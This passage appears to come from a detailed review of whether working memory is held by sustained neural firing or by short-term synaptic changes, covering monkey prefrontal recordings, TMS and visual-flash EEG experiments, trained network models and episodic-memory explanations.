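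If the theory is right, synapses can hold a memory for a passing purpose, which counts against the medium line, although the evidence so far is about remembered items, not goals. Support for the duration line is mixed. In the model, a synaptic change that fades in seconds is distinct from the weights it scales, but physiologists report decay times from one second to 19 minutes, and perhaps hours, with no obvious gap at which to draw the line.

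## Whether prefrontal firing stops while a monkey remembers

In the synaptic theory, a group of neurons can stop firing and still hold a memory. The most detailed recordings for testing this in a living brain come from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, and for a long time they seemed to show that neurons keep firing while a monkey remembers. In 1971, Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander reported that many prefrontal cells raised their firing while a monkey waited to act on something it had seen. Kubota and Niki independently described such delay activity the same year. Fuster's group had already found that cooling this part of the cortex reversibly impaired monkeys on tasks with a delay.

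In a common version of the task, the monkey stares at a spot in the centre of a screen while a square flashes at one of eight places around it. After a delay the spot disappears, and the monkey earns a drink by looking where the square was. The remembered place is also where the monkey intends to look, so this task comes closer to testing momentary goals than a picture-memory task does. It cannot separate the memory from the intention, though, because the monkey can prepare the eye movement as soon as it sees the square.

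### Firing that sustains itself

Wang (2021), in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity*, reviews the evidence for the standard explanation, which is that delay activity is an *attractor*, a state to which a network returns after a small disturbance. Cells that prefer the same place excite one another. Let *r* be the group's firing rate above its resting level, in pulses per second, and suppose that

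τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + 50*r*²/(400 + *r*²)

The first term is the decay of the firing. The second is the group's drive from its own pulses, which is weak at low rates and levels off near 50. The numbers are only illustrative. The two terms balance at rates of 0, 10 and 40. If a cue raises the rate to 15, the drive is 18, so the rate climbs to 40 and stays there after the cue has gone. If a disturbance then lowers the rate to 30, the drive is about 35 and the rate recovers. At a rate of 8, the drive is only about 7, and the firing dies out. The group therefore has two stable states, rest at 0 and remembering at 40, with a threshold at 10. Wang compares such a network to a golf course with several valleys, where a ball rolls back after a gentle tap and only a hard stroke sends it into another valley.

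Some of the theory's predictions have held up well. The theory requires slow excitation, which pointed to the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell whose channels stay open for a relatively long time. When experimenters applied a drug that blocks one type of NMDA receptor to monkeys' prefrontal cells, the delay activity almost disappeared. Other researchers used light to briefly disturb a premotor area in mice that had learned to lick left or right after a short wait. The neurons' activity then settled at one of two end points. On some trials it settled at the wrong one, and the mouse licked the wrong way.

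The attractor theory does not require each cell to fire steadily. Only 5 to 10 per cent of recorded cells keep a constant rate through the delay, and many others speed up or slow down. Wang also counts a group that fires in repeated bursts as an attractor, even if the bursts depend on facilitation. By that definition, the middle regime of the synaptic theory is a form of persistent activity, so gaps in the firing alone do not refute the attractor theory. To refute it, the firing would have to stop for good, or for so long that only something other than the firing could bring the memory back.

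Wang also disputes Stokes's argument that silent storage saves energy. In two of the classic monkey tasks, the distribution of firing rates across prefrontal cells is about the same during the delay as before the cue. Presumably some cells fire less while others fire more, so remembering adds little to total firing.

### What an average can hide

Much of the classic evidence consists of averages. An experimenter records a cell over 100 trials with the same cue and averages its firing at each moment. If the cell switches at random between 20 pulses per second and 5, spending half its time at each, then at any given moment it will be at 20 on about half the trials and at 5 on the rest. The plotted average will be a steady, raised line near 12.5 throughout the delay, even though the cell never fired at that rate.

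Averaging can also make the brain's electrical rhythms look steady. *Frontotemporal bursting supports human working memory* (2025) recounts that the power of the fast gamma rhythm in monkeys' prefrontal cortex stays high through the delay when averaged across trials, but single trials show short bursts. Wang answers that single cells often fire persistently while weak rhythms come and go around them. If memory consisted of brief bursts, a cell's firing should also be much more variable during the delay than at rest, but data from three monkey experiments contradict this.

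Recording one cell at a time also can't show whether, when one cell lapses, others with the same preference keep firing or lapse too. In 2018 Constantinidis and colleagues argued for persistent firing, and Lundqvist, Herman and Miller argued against it in the same journal. According to the Picower Institute's *To understand working memory, scientists must resolve this debate*, Miller's side at MIT called for researchers to record whole populations of cells, analyse every trial separately, use harder tasks and measure rhythms as well as pulses. Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of active recording sites, made the first two practical in monkeys.

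### On and Off states

Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, used these probes in three monkeys. The square appeared for 50 milliseconds, and the delay lasted about a second and a half. Over 25 sessions they recorded 8,225 units, about 329 at a time. Each unit was either a single cell or a mixed signal from a few neighbouring cells. The averages resembled those in earlier studies, and in a typical session 44 per cent of the neurons had delay activity that depended on the square's location.

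To look at single trials, the researchers trained a classifier on all the other trials to tell the cued place from the one opposite, then measured its confidence at each moment of the remaining trial. On most trials, confidence was high just after the cue, then fell to about 0.5 (chance level) and recovered several times before the monkey moved. In 19 of the 25 sessions, a model with two levels of confidence fitted better than a model with one.

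They called a stretch of time *On* if confidence was clearly higher than that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and *Off* if the two were indistinguishable. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average and Off states 146. A trial had about 2.4 On states and 3.7 Off states, or roughly a second in total, which leaves at least 400 milliseconds of a typical trial in neither category. The exact durations are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers smoothed the firing rates over 100 milliseconds, and half of the Off states lasted no longer than that.

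A drop in the classifier's confidence could reflect a decoding error rather than a change in the neurons' firing. To rule this out, Panichello and colleagues used half of the units to label the states and examined the other half. Cue location explained 8.2 per cent of the variance in these other units' firing rates during On states and 0.7 per cent during Off states. Their average rate was above its pre-cue level in On states and indistinguishable from it in Off states. A classifier trained only on Off states did not do reliably better than chance, which counts against a second code that the first classifier had missed. The state at the moment the monkey was free to move also predicted how quickly and accurately it responded.

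So the monkeys' local populations did lapse together, and the memory usually survived. That does not yet show that changes in synaptic strength carried it across the gap. If synaptic facilitation fades with a time constant of one second, it loses only about 14 per cent of its strength in 146 milliseconds, so it could easily have carried the memory. But currents through NMDA receptors also outlast a pulse by about a tenth of a second, and might bridge many of these gaps without any change in synaptic strength.

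### Reading connections from firing

For more direct evidence, the researchers looked for signs of connections between cells with *cross-correlograms*, which show how often cell B fires one millisecond after a pulse from cell A, two milliseconds after, and so on. Suppose A fires 1,000 times and B fires 10 times per second regardless of A. The count at each one-millisecond delay will then be about 10. If the count at three milliseconds is 60, something links the two cells, plausibly a synapse from A to B, because a pulse takes about that long to travel down a fibre and act on the next cell.

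Panichello and colleagues first subtracted what they would expect if each pulse had moved at random within a 25-millisecond window, which removes slower fluctuations that the cells share. They then counted a pair as functionally connected if the peak came within 10 milliseconds and stood more than seven standard deviations above the background. About 1.4 per cent of pairs met both criteria. They mapped the connected pairs for each place and counted those that appeared in one map but not in another.

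The maps for different places differed more than expected by chance. The difference remained when the researchers analyzed only Off states, but it was not significant when they analyzed only On states (*P* = 0.129). Pairs of cells that had both responded to a cue were connected during the delay after that cue 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. The synaptic theory predicts this if the cue strengthens connections among the cells it excites.

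However, a cross-correlogram measures the timing of pulses, not the strength of a synapse. A third cell that excites both A and B, and reaches B slightly later, produces the same peak. *Nondifferentiable activity in the brain* reports that many correlograms from real neurons show large undulations and cusps, and that the classical method of finding synapses from them often fails because unconnected cells can receive common background activity. *Estimating short-term synaptic plasticity from pre- and postsynaptic spiking* adds that common input is weak when a network's firing is irregular and strong when it is synchronous. In its simulation, all the neurons fired more in step when a larger share of their input was common. The amount of common input may therefore differ between On and Off states. The 25-millisecond correction does not remove common input that varies on a shorter timescale.

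The peak also depends on how close cell B is to its firing threshold, because an unchanged synapse triggers more pulses in a cell that is nearly ready to fire. Panichello and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only places for which the cells fired at similar rates, and the result was the same. The results also don't show that the maps held more information in Off states than in On states, because finding a significant result in one but not the other doesn't test the difference between them.

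Despite the term "activity-silent", the cells must have been firing in the Off states, because the correlograms contain nothing but pulses. The relative timing of those pulses must also have differed with the remembered place. The information in the firing rates disappears in an Off state. The synapses may be holding the memory and shaping the timing, but the timing may also be part of how the memory survives.

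### A search for silence

Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, reached a different conclusion. The senior author, Constantinidis, led the 2018 defence of persistent firing. They recorded 2,297 single cells and 837 mixed signals from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys over 13 sessions, with a three-second delay.

In an example trial, they pooled 253 units from one site and divided the delay into 60 bins of 50 milliseconds. The cue was at the place that the site as a whole preferred, and firing was higher than before the cue in 57 of the bins. When the cue was at a place that the site did not prefer, firing was higher in only one bin. An experimenter who had chosen the second place could have concluded that there was no persistent activity. The example shows that continuous firing can occur within a single trial, but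 not how common it is.

The test for silence covered far more data. Mozumder and colleagues took groups of at least five cells that preferred the same place, merged their pulses into one stream and measured the longest gap. In a group that fires at random, the longest gap shrinks steadily as the firing rate rises. If the whole group sometimes shuts down for 100 milliseconds, the longest gap stays at least that long however high the rate, so the line relating gap to rate flattens. The researchers confirmed this on simulated data. They then shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which destroys any coordination between cells, and compared the real line with the shuffled ones. The real line was steeper, the opposite of what shared silences would produce. The cells appeared to fire at different times, filling the delay more evenly than chance would.

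This does not contradict the On and Off states, because the two groups were looking for different things. In the simulated silences, every cell stopped firing. In an Off state, cells return to their firing rate from before the cue, which averaged 5.8 pulses per second in Panichello and colleagues' recordings. At that rate, five cells would together still produce about four pulses in an Off state of average length, so a test based on the longest gap would have trouble detecting such a state. The test rules out a complete shutdown of the group, which the 2024 results do not require.

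Mozumder and colleagues also found Off states when they applied a similar classifier to seven further sessions, in which they recorded from prefrontal and parietal cortex at the same time. Parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, also shows delay activity. During prefrontal Off states, the tuning of prefrontal cells to the remembered place fell by 78 per cent. The researchers seem to have measured this in the same cells that they used to label the states, which would exaggerate the drop. The comparison across areas avoids this problem. During prefrontal Off states, tuning in parietal cells fell by 30 per cent, and during parietal Off states, tuning in prefrontal cells fell by 12 per cent. The lapses were therefore weakly linked, and one area usually kept much of its information while the other had lost it.

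They also compared real populations with artificial ones made by combining cells from different trials. If the cells lapse together, the artificial populations should be easier to decode, since some cells will often be firing while others lapse. The artificial populations were easier to decode in 7 of the 13 sessions and harder in one, with no difference in the other five. But the gap was just as large while the square was on the screen and while the monkey was moving its eyes, when it didn't need to rely on memory. The lapses may therefore come from general fluctuations in the state of the cortex, perhaps due to chemicals such as dopamine, rather than from a mechanism for storing memories.

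| | Panichello and colleagues | Mozumder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Information in firing rates | Lapses several times in a trial | Also fluctuates, with weak links between areas |
| Firing during a lapse | Falls to the rate before the cue | Falls, but never stops completely |
| What keeps the memory | Intermittent firing together with altered synapses | Mainly firing across many cells and areas, with synapses perhaps helping |

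Researchers still disagree about how much synapses contribute to holding the memory. Mozumder and colleagues accept that short-term plasticity may help to sustain a memory when firing subsides, but they think it does so less effectively than firing, because trials with more lapses at the preferred place were more likely to end in errors. The 2024 data also link lapses to worse performance, so both sides agree on that point. The activity-silent account is weakened by the fact that a single probe samples only one small patch of cortex. When that patch lapses, cells a few millimetres away, or in another region, may still be firing for the remembered place. Nobody has yet recorded enough of the brain at once to rule this out.

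No formal reply to either paper seems to have appeared in 2026, but related work has moved towards a mixed account. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States* treats persistent firing and synaptic traces as complementary. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Watanabe and Funahashi had monkeys remember a place while they did an unrelated attention task. Prefrontal firing that encoded the place disappeared during the second task and came back afterwards. The lapse was longer than an Off state, and NMDA currents could hardly bridge it. In the 2026 recordings, a trace of a stimulus from the previous trial likewise fell to chance and later returned. As before, though, another area may have kept the information in the meantime.

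### Networks trained to remember

Masse and colleagues (2019) trained artificial networks on memory tasks and let each find its own solution. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning that their units feed back on one another over time, and their connections could facilitate or depress as in the synaptic theory. In one task, the network received a pattern of dots moving in some direction and had to indicate after a delay whether a second pattern moved the same way. According to Wang, who worked on the study, the connections held the direction when the delay was short, and the firing carried little information about it. As the researchers lengthened the delay beyond the synapses' time constants, the trained networks relied more and more on firing.

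In another version, the network had to report whether the second direction matched the first one rotated by 90 degrees. Its firing now carried information even when the delay was short. Across nine tasks, the more a task required the network to change what it remembered, the more information its firing carried during the delay. Wang concludes that altered synapses are enough for passive storage, but that manipulating a memory takes firing, because cells communicate by pulses. Wang adds that a fading trace would cope poorly with distractions, since the latest stimulus leaves the strongest mark whether or not it matters.

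This may help to explain why the monkeys could tolerate lapses in firing, since looking at a remembered place requires little manipulation. The cook fetching a lemon could perhaps also rely on a silent trace until she reached the shop. If the shop had no lemons and she had to work out what to use instead, the goal would have to be active. But a trained network shows only which solutions work and are easy for training to find, and the brain may use others.

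Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, compared such networks with a real brain. They recorded from 256 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of one monkey as it remembered an object for one to four seconds, sometimes with a distracting object shown halfway through. The monkey was right about 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers could decode the object from the firing for only about a second after the object disappeared, and decoding accuracy then drifted towards chance. A classifier could still tell the delay from the period before the object appeared, so the firing still indicated that a trial was under way but carried little information about which object the monkey had seen.

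The researchers then trained about 2,000 networks on the same task. Some had fixed connections. Others had plastic connections, which changed during the trial according to either the sending cell's activity alone, as in the 2008 theory, or the activity of both cells. All the main types learned the task. In the fixed networks, the object could be decoded accurately from the firing throughout the delay. In the plastic networks, the accuracy of this decoding fell, as in the monkey, but the object could still be read from the connections. The networks whose connections depended on both cells resembled the monkey most. Plastic networks also kept working after losing up to half of their connections, whereas fixed ones failed after losing 10 to 20 per cent.

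MIT News' *Holding information in mind may mean storing it among synapses* overstates this result by presenting it as strongly favouring the synaptic account and contradicting the traditional one. The researchers measured each network's resemblance to the monkey by correlating their curves of decoding accuracy over time. A network that stores the object in its connections will naturally match a falling curve, but the monkey's curve might also fall if its brain stored the object in the firing of cells the electrodes missed. Kozachkov and colleagues found that decoding from only a sample of each network's units left the ranking unchanged, but this does not cover the case in which the relevant cells are somewhere else.

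In the same simulations, LSTM and GRU networks, two standard machine-learning designs, were the most robust to damage and noise, but they resembled the monkey less than the plastic networks did. Fixed networks also withstood noise in their activity better than plastic ones. Short-term plasticity may be how a cortex holds a memory, but these simulations give no reason to think that every good memory system needs it.

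None of the recordings can show how a monkey remembers the rule of the task, because a classifier can detect only what differs between trials. The monkey had learned over many sessions to look where the square had been, and this rule was the same on every trial.

If a monkey's memory of a place survives lapses in the firing rates that encode it, that would count against the medium line. This is unproven, because the surviving pulses or firing in other areas could be holding the memory. The trained networks give some support to the role line, because information they had to work on showed up in their firing, while information they only had to keep briefly could stay in their connections.

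## Recovering an unattended memory with a pulse or a flash

The monkeys in these recordings had one place to remember and could attend to it throughout the delay. Experiments with people can separate remembering an item from attending to it. People hold two items in mind, and partway through each trial they learn which one they will need next. The other item is then like the second half of the speaker's two-part question. The items are faces, words, colours and tilted lines, not goals, but people's need for them changes during the trial, so researchers can study what happens to an item while it isn't needed.

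### Two items and a cue

Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, used a typical version of the task. Two items appear for two seconds, one above the centre of the screen and one below, each from a different category (faces, words or fields of moving dots). Five seconds after they vanish, a dashed line above or below the centre shows which item will be tested first. Researchers call this a *retro-cue* because it appears after the items have gone. Another 4.5 seconds later, a test item appears, and the person decides whether it matches the cued item (for words, whether the two rhyme). A second cue follows, equally likely to point to either item, then another delay and test.

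Between the first cue and the first test, the cued item is *attended*. The other item is *unattended* because the person doesn't need it yet but may need it later. After the second cue, the uncued item is *discarded* because it can no longer be tested.

Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, first ran the task in an fMRI scanner. They trained a classifier on data from people remembering a single item, then applied it to the two-item trials, using the category missing from each trial as a baseline. Until the first cue, the evidence for both remembered categories was above the baseline. After the cue, the evidence for the unattended category fell to the baseline, while the evidence for the attended one stayed up. If the second cue pointed to the unattended item, the pattern reversed, and people answered the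 second test accurately. They had therefore kept the item even while the classifier could not detect it. In Fulvio and Postle's version, the gap between the two cues is about seven seconds, which is too long for facilitation to bridge but not for augmentation.

### A magnetic pulse

In *transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS), a coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons under it fire. Rose and colleagues reasoned that if altered connections hold the unattended item, a burst of firing unrelated to the item will spread along those connections and produce a pattern that depends on the item. In the synaptic model, a non-specific input revives a marked group of neurons in much the same way.

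The EEG experiment had 18 sessions and 2,952 trials, with one pulse two to three seconds after the first cue. As in the scanner, the unattended item could no longer be decoded after the cue. The pulse briefly made its category decodable again, and decoding then fell back to baseline. The Bayes factor was 3.64, meaning that the data were 3.64 times as likely if the pulse had an effect as if it had none, which statisticians usually call moderate evidence. The effect was larger and lasted longer when the pulse hit a region that favoured the unattended item's category (a Bayes factor of 4.02) than when it hit another region (1.72, which is hardly any evidence).

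In another experiment, with different people and 1,152 trials, Rose and colleagues aimed every pulse at the same spot in the right parietal cortex and added a pulse after the second cue. The pulse again revealed the unattended item, this time with a Bayes factor of 9.8. It did not reveal the discarded item, and the data were 3.4 times as likely if there was nothing to reveal as if there was.

These classifiers detected categories, so a "face" result after a pulse could mean that the brain had recovered the particular face or only something general about faces. Rose and colleagues therefore checked whether the pulse changed people's answers. In 20 per cent of the tests, the test item was the unattended item, which people had to reject because the question was about the other one. They wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse than without one (a Bayes factor of 3.48), but only in the first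 test, when they might still need the item later. This suggests that the pulse brought back the item and not just its category.

Besides being useless, the discarded item was several seconds older than the unattended one, and the person had taken a test in the meantime. Fulvio and Postle removed these differences by adding trials with only one cue and one test. In these trials the uncued item became useless as soon as the cue appeared, but it was exactly as old as an unattended item in the two-test trials. With 12 people, they found again that a pulse increased wrong acceptances of the unattended item (a Bayes factor of 3.39). In the one-test trials the Bayes factor was 0.12, so the data were about eight times as likely if the pulse did not increase these errors. Fulvio and Postle conclude that people can remove an item from working memory as soon as it stops being useful. The sample is small,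 but it is the size they calculated they needed from the earlier results.

### A flash

In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) replaced the pulse with a flash of a bright image unrelated to the task. They compare the method to sonar. The flash is the same on every trial, so any difference in the brain's response must come from the brain's state when the flash arrived.

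In the first experiment, 30 people saw two striped patches, one on each side of the screen, and remembered the tilt of both. A cue then showed which one would be tested, and the flash came 0.9 seconds after the cue disappeared. Participants then judged whether a new patch was turned clockwise or anticlockwise from the cued one.

To decode the tilt, Wolff and colleagues compared the pattern of voltages across the scalp on one trial with the average patterns from other trials, grouped by how far their tilt differed from that trial's. If *s*(θ) is the similarity to trials whose tilt differs by θ, the decoding score is in essence

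score = average over θ of *s*(θ) cos 2θ

The weight cos 2θ is 1 when two tilts are the same, 0 when they differ by 45 degrees and −1 when they differ by 90 degrees. The score is therefore positive if similar tilts produce similar patterns and close to zero if the EEG contains no information about tilt. Its units are arbitrary, so it can't be read as a percentage of correct guesses. A score consistently above zero across people is evidence that the EEG contains information about tilt.

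After the flash it did so for the cued tilt, from 148 to 398 milliseconds (*P* = 0.002). There was no sign of the other tilt, which people could discard (*P* = 0.687). People judged the test patch more accurately on trials with a higher score for the cued tilt.

Only the second experiment, with 19 people, involved an unattended item. People had to remember both tilts, one for each of two tests, and knew in advance which would be tested first. Decoding of the unattended tilt, the one for the later test, fell to chance about half a second after the patches appeared. The flash at 1.2 seconds made both tilts decodable, though the result for the unattended one was only just significant when averaged over the whole response (*P* = 0.045). After the first test, a second flash revealed the tilt that people still needed, but did not reliably reveal the one they had finished with (*P* = 0.112).

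The flash seems to disturb memory less than the magnetic pulse does. When Wolff and colleagues varied the interval between flash and test in 20 other people, accuracy didn't change. The flash also evoked a different pattern from the one the patches had evoked while on the screen, so the group thinks the flash reveals a hidden state without returning the item to attention. But *Phase-dependent amplification of working memory content and performance* (2020) found that both decoding and accuracy depended on the phase of the brain's slow rhythms when a flash arrived. At the best phases, people did better with a flash than without one, a benefit that averaging over all phases could hide.

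When the test items are tilts, a person can remember one as a position, such as a point on the edge of a circle, and direct attention or even the eyes there. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using colours. Thirty people each completed 1,536 trials, in which they saw two coloured discs one after the other in the same place. A number showed which one to report, the flash followed, and they chose the colour on a wheel that was turned at random on each trial.

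The flash revealed the cued colour and, more weakly, the uncued one (*P* = 0.008), even though people knew they would not be asked about it. Their reports also shifted slightly away from the uncued colour. If they had sometimes remembered the wrong disc, their errors should have shifted towards its colour. Kandemir and colleagues suggest that the brain may stop maintaining a discarded item and let it fade instead of deleting it. Their larger number of trials may have revealed a weak trace that earlier studies missed, or colours may be different from tilts. In either case, the result weakens the claim that a cue can wipe an item from the hidden state.

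### Whether the item was ever silent

In these experiments, researchers infer that a memory is silent when a classifier fails to decode it, but the classifier may fail because the signal is weak. In 2017, Schneegans and Bays simulated a two-item task with their sustained-firing model, in which a cue strengthens one item and weakens the other. With realistic noise, the simulated fMRI signal lost information during the delay and regained it after a cue, matching results previously taken as evidence for silent storage.

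An unattended item can easily look silent even though its firing never stopped. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two items whose signals differ by half a standard deviation of the noise. It will be right on about 60 per cent of trials, and an experimenter will need about 160 trials for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it does better than guessing. If lack of attention cuts the difference to a fifth of that size, the classifier will be right on about 52 per cent of trials, and the experimenter will need about 3,900 trials for the same chance. An experiment with a few hundred trials will therefore usually fail to detect the unattended item.

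A flash may also help a classifier without affecting any hidden trace, by raising the signal from an active trace relative to the noise. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, set out both this explanation and the alternative, that the flash could disturb a network whose connections hold the item.

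Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, supported the objection by reanalysing Wolff's own recordings. They could decode the unattended tilt during the delay, though not at every moment, from the strength of *alpha* rhythms, which cycle 8 to 12 times per second. They also found a sustained code for unattended tilts in the raw voltage, but only by restricting the analysis to sessions with strong decoding early in the delay. Those sessions showed no such code for discarded tilts, so the signal was not just an after-effect of seeing the patches. In *Correction* (2022), Barbosa and colleagues withdrew one inset of a figure and one sentence because their baseline period contained traces of the unattended item, which made a comparison with shuffled data invalid. The corrected figure still shows the sustained code. By contrast, Muhle-Karbe, Myers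 and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, found that spontaneous activity during the delay reflected the item selected for the next decision, while the item kept for later appeared only in the brain's response to a stimulus.

Kandemir and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their data, alpha power carried information about the cued colour up to the flash and after it, but lost information about the uncued colour about half a second after the cue. The voltage response to the flash still contained information about the uncued colour, so alpha activity can't be what the flash amplified. However, participants no longer needed that colour, and the dispute is mainly about items they still need.

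*Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (Weng, Borst and Akyürek, 2026) tested such items directly. Twenty-eight people remembered two tilts for two tests, whose order they knew, and the first flash came after a delay of one or three seconds. When the flash came after one second, alpha power still carried information about the unattended tilt. This supports Barbosa and colleagues, because Wolff's flash came at the same point. In the three-second delay, alpha power carried information about the unattended tilt for only about the first 1.7 seconds, but about the attended tilt almost to the end. Weng and colleagues conclude that sustained alpha activity reflects attention and not storage in general.

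The evidence for silence late in the three-second delay is weak, though. The Bayes factors for the unattended tilt were 0.51 for voltage and 0.59 for alpha power, so the data were less than twice as likely without a signal as with one. Weng and colleagues also accept that EEG might miss activity in other parts of the brain. The flash no longer revealed the unattended tilt reliably (*P* = 0.060), yet people were right about it on 78.8 per cent of trials, compared with 80.0 per cent after the short delay. If the flash reads a synaptic trace that fades in a second or two, most of what people remembered after three seconds must have been stored elsewhere.

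### A lasting trace in place of a fading one

Brains can also keep information without continuous firing through *episodic memory*, which is memory for particular events, such as where one parked this morning. It depends on the hippocampus, which learns quickly enough to form a memory after a single exposure. Beukers, Buschman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?* that episodic memory could explain the results of the two-item tasks without the need for a separate silent store.

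They call a trace episodic if it lasts, and activity-silent working memory if it fades unless something refreshes it or disappears when new information overwrites it. The trace's location doesn't matter, so a lasting trace in the prefrontal cortex would support their account, and a trace in the hippocampus that faded within seconds would not.

Recovering a memory with a pulse or a flash doesn't show which of the two kinds of trace held it. TMS can activate a network that includes the hippocampus, and firing evoked by a flash can spread from visual cortex to the hippocampus and trigger retrieval there. A flash can also reveal something that was learned slowly. *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group in which targets appeared in some places more often than in others over many trials. People developed a bias that did not show in the ongoing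 EEG, but a neutral display made it decodable.

Lasting traces, however, would get in the way of new memories, an effect called *proactive interference*. Working-memory experiments use the same few kinds of item for hundreds of trials, partly to keep episodic memory out of the tasks. If every trial leaves a lasting trace, by trial 200 a person has stored 199 earlier pairs, many of them much like the current one. A trace that fades between trials avoids this interference.

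Beukers and colleagues answer that the brain stores each item together with its context, and retrieves the items whose context best matches the present one. They describe three kinds of context that could be active in working memory. A *trial tag* stays the same during a trial and changes abruptly at its end. A *position code* marks an item's place, such as left or right. A *drifting context* changes gradually all the time, so it resembles its recent states more than older ones.

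A small calculation shows how this could reproduce Wolff's second experiment. In this example, each stored item gets 1 point if its trial tag matches the present one, 1 point if its position code matches, and between 0 and 1 for how closely the drifting context resembles its state when the person saw the item. An item comes back if it scores more than 1.6. The person expects to be tested on the left item first and the right item second.

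| Stored item | Flash before the left item's test | Flash before the right item's test |
|---|---|---|
| Left, this trial | 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 1 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Right, this trial | 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 |
| Left, previous trial | 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, previous trial | 0 + 1·0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.0 |

The flash before the left item's test brings back both current items. The later flash brings back only the right item because, although the left item's trace is still there, the context no longer matches it well enough. Neither flash brings back anything from the previous trial, because that trial's tag is wrong.

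Beukers and colleagues argue that a person who can't keep two tilts active may still be able to keep three kinds of context active, because context requires less information. Choosing between left and right takes one bit, whereas storing one of 16 tilts takes four, and a drifting context need not carry any recoverable information as long as it keeps changing.

Their account predicts that disrupting the hippocampus will impair memory for unattended items, and that a pulse or a flash will raise hippocampal activity and produce signs of retrieval there. Interference should fall and memory should improve as the brain's trial tags differ more from one trial to the next. Corrupting a tag in mid-trial should impair retrieval. If the short bursts of gamma activity that supporters of the synaptic theory interpret as refreshing are really moments of retrieval, they should be synchronised between the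 prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

Fulvio and Postle's one-test trials are hard for the account to explain. The discarded item in these trials is as old as the unattended item in the two-test trials, and it also comes from the current trial and the uncued position. Both items score 1.8 in the table, so a pulse should revive both or neither. The account can explain the difference only by adding that people give less weight to the uncued item's context when they know they won't need the item. Beukers and colleagues do allow people to weight parts of the context strategically, but an account with so many adjustable parts can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the context itself.

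### Evidence about how long the trace lasts

The clearest evidence that the hippocampus matters at short delays comes from patients with damage to it and the surrounding medial temporal lobe. Beukers and colleagues report that Olson and colleagues found such patients did worse than healthy people after only 4 seconds when they could not rehearse the material in words. Goodrich and colleagues later found deficits after 1 second, even with a single item. Episodic memory also intrudes on short tasks in healthy people. In a study by Hoskin and colleagues, people holding a few words in mind confused them with other words they had learned in the same context.

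This shows that the medial temporal lobe contributes to tasks with short delays, but not that lasting traces hold unattended items. A single item is normally attended, so a deficit after one second could come from perceiving or encoding it badly. Synapses in the hippocampus can also strengthen briefly, so damage there could remove a fading trace as well as a lasting one. Beukers and colleagues list testing patients on the two-cue task as an experiment still to be done.

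Research on the hippocampus during this task is at an early stage. In a conference poster, *Hippocampus involvement in a dual-retrocue working memory task*, Walsh, Smith and colleagues scanned nine people with high-resolution 7-tesla fMRI. The hippocampus did not stay active through the delays. When the second cue pointed to the unattended item, the left posterior hippocampus showed a trend towards representing that item more strongly, as would be expected if the item were being retrieved. With so few people and only trends, the result justifies a larger study but little more. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe* (2021) reports that single cells in this region went quiet and then fired again for a remembered picture, but the memory could have been held inside the region or elsewhere while the cells were quiet.

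Oberauer and Awh reviewed the wider evidence in 2022 and doubted that it requires a silent form of working memory. They thought long-term memory could account for much of what people retain about items outside attention. Like Beukers and colleagues, they argued partly from simplicity, since everyone agrees that episodic memory exists and works quickly. But simplicity counts for less here because physiologists have also directly measured short-lived changes in synapses.

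Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, measured how much people remember when their attention is fully occupied. Twenty people were given about seven letters each to remember. After every letter, they spent six seconds deciding as fast as they could whether digits were odd or even. They then recalled 1.05 letters on average, or 0.48 if they first counted backwards for another minute. In a second experiment, 20 others repeated "ba-bi-bou" aloud to prevent rehearsal. They recalled 0.95 letters immediately and 0.62 after the extra minute.

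Forgetting in the first experiment therefore slowed sharply. People lost about 85 per cent of the letters in some 40 seconds, and at that rate the extra minute would have cut recall from 1.05 letters to about 0.06, an eighth of what they actually recalled. Pougeon and colleagues conclude that about half or more of the small remainder comes from long-term memory, while most letters were in a store that vanishes unless attention refreshes it. They think this fits the synaptic theory better than the idea that people offload unattended items to long-term memory. However, the digit task may have disrupted memory more than counting did, and a loss over 40 seconds is not by itself evidence of a trace that fades in one or two seconds. Pougeon and colleagues also note that a drifting context could explain why a minute's delay makes recall harder.

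An experiment on locations that people hadn't consciously seen gives some support to the other side. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) flashed a square at one of 20 places and then masked it. When people said they had seen nothing, they still picked the right place on 22 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent by chance, and on 21 per cent after a delay of 4 seconds. In a separate experiment, they were roughly correct as often after 4 seconds as with no delay. Sustained brain activity for the unseen square had disappeared. Trübutschek and colleagues attribute the result to slowly decaying synaptic changes, but a trace with a time constant of one second would have lost 98 per cent of its strength after 4 seconds, so a slower or lasting trace more easily explains why performance didn't fall.

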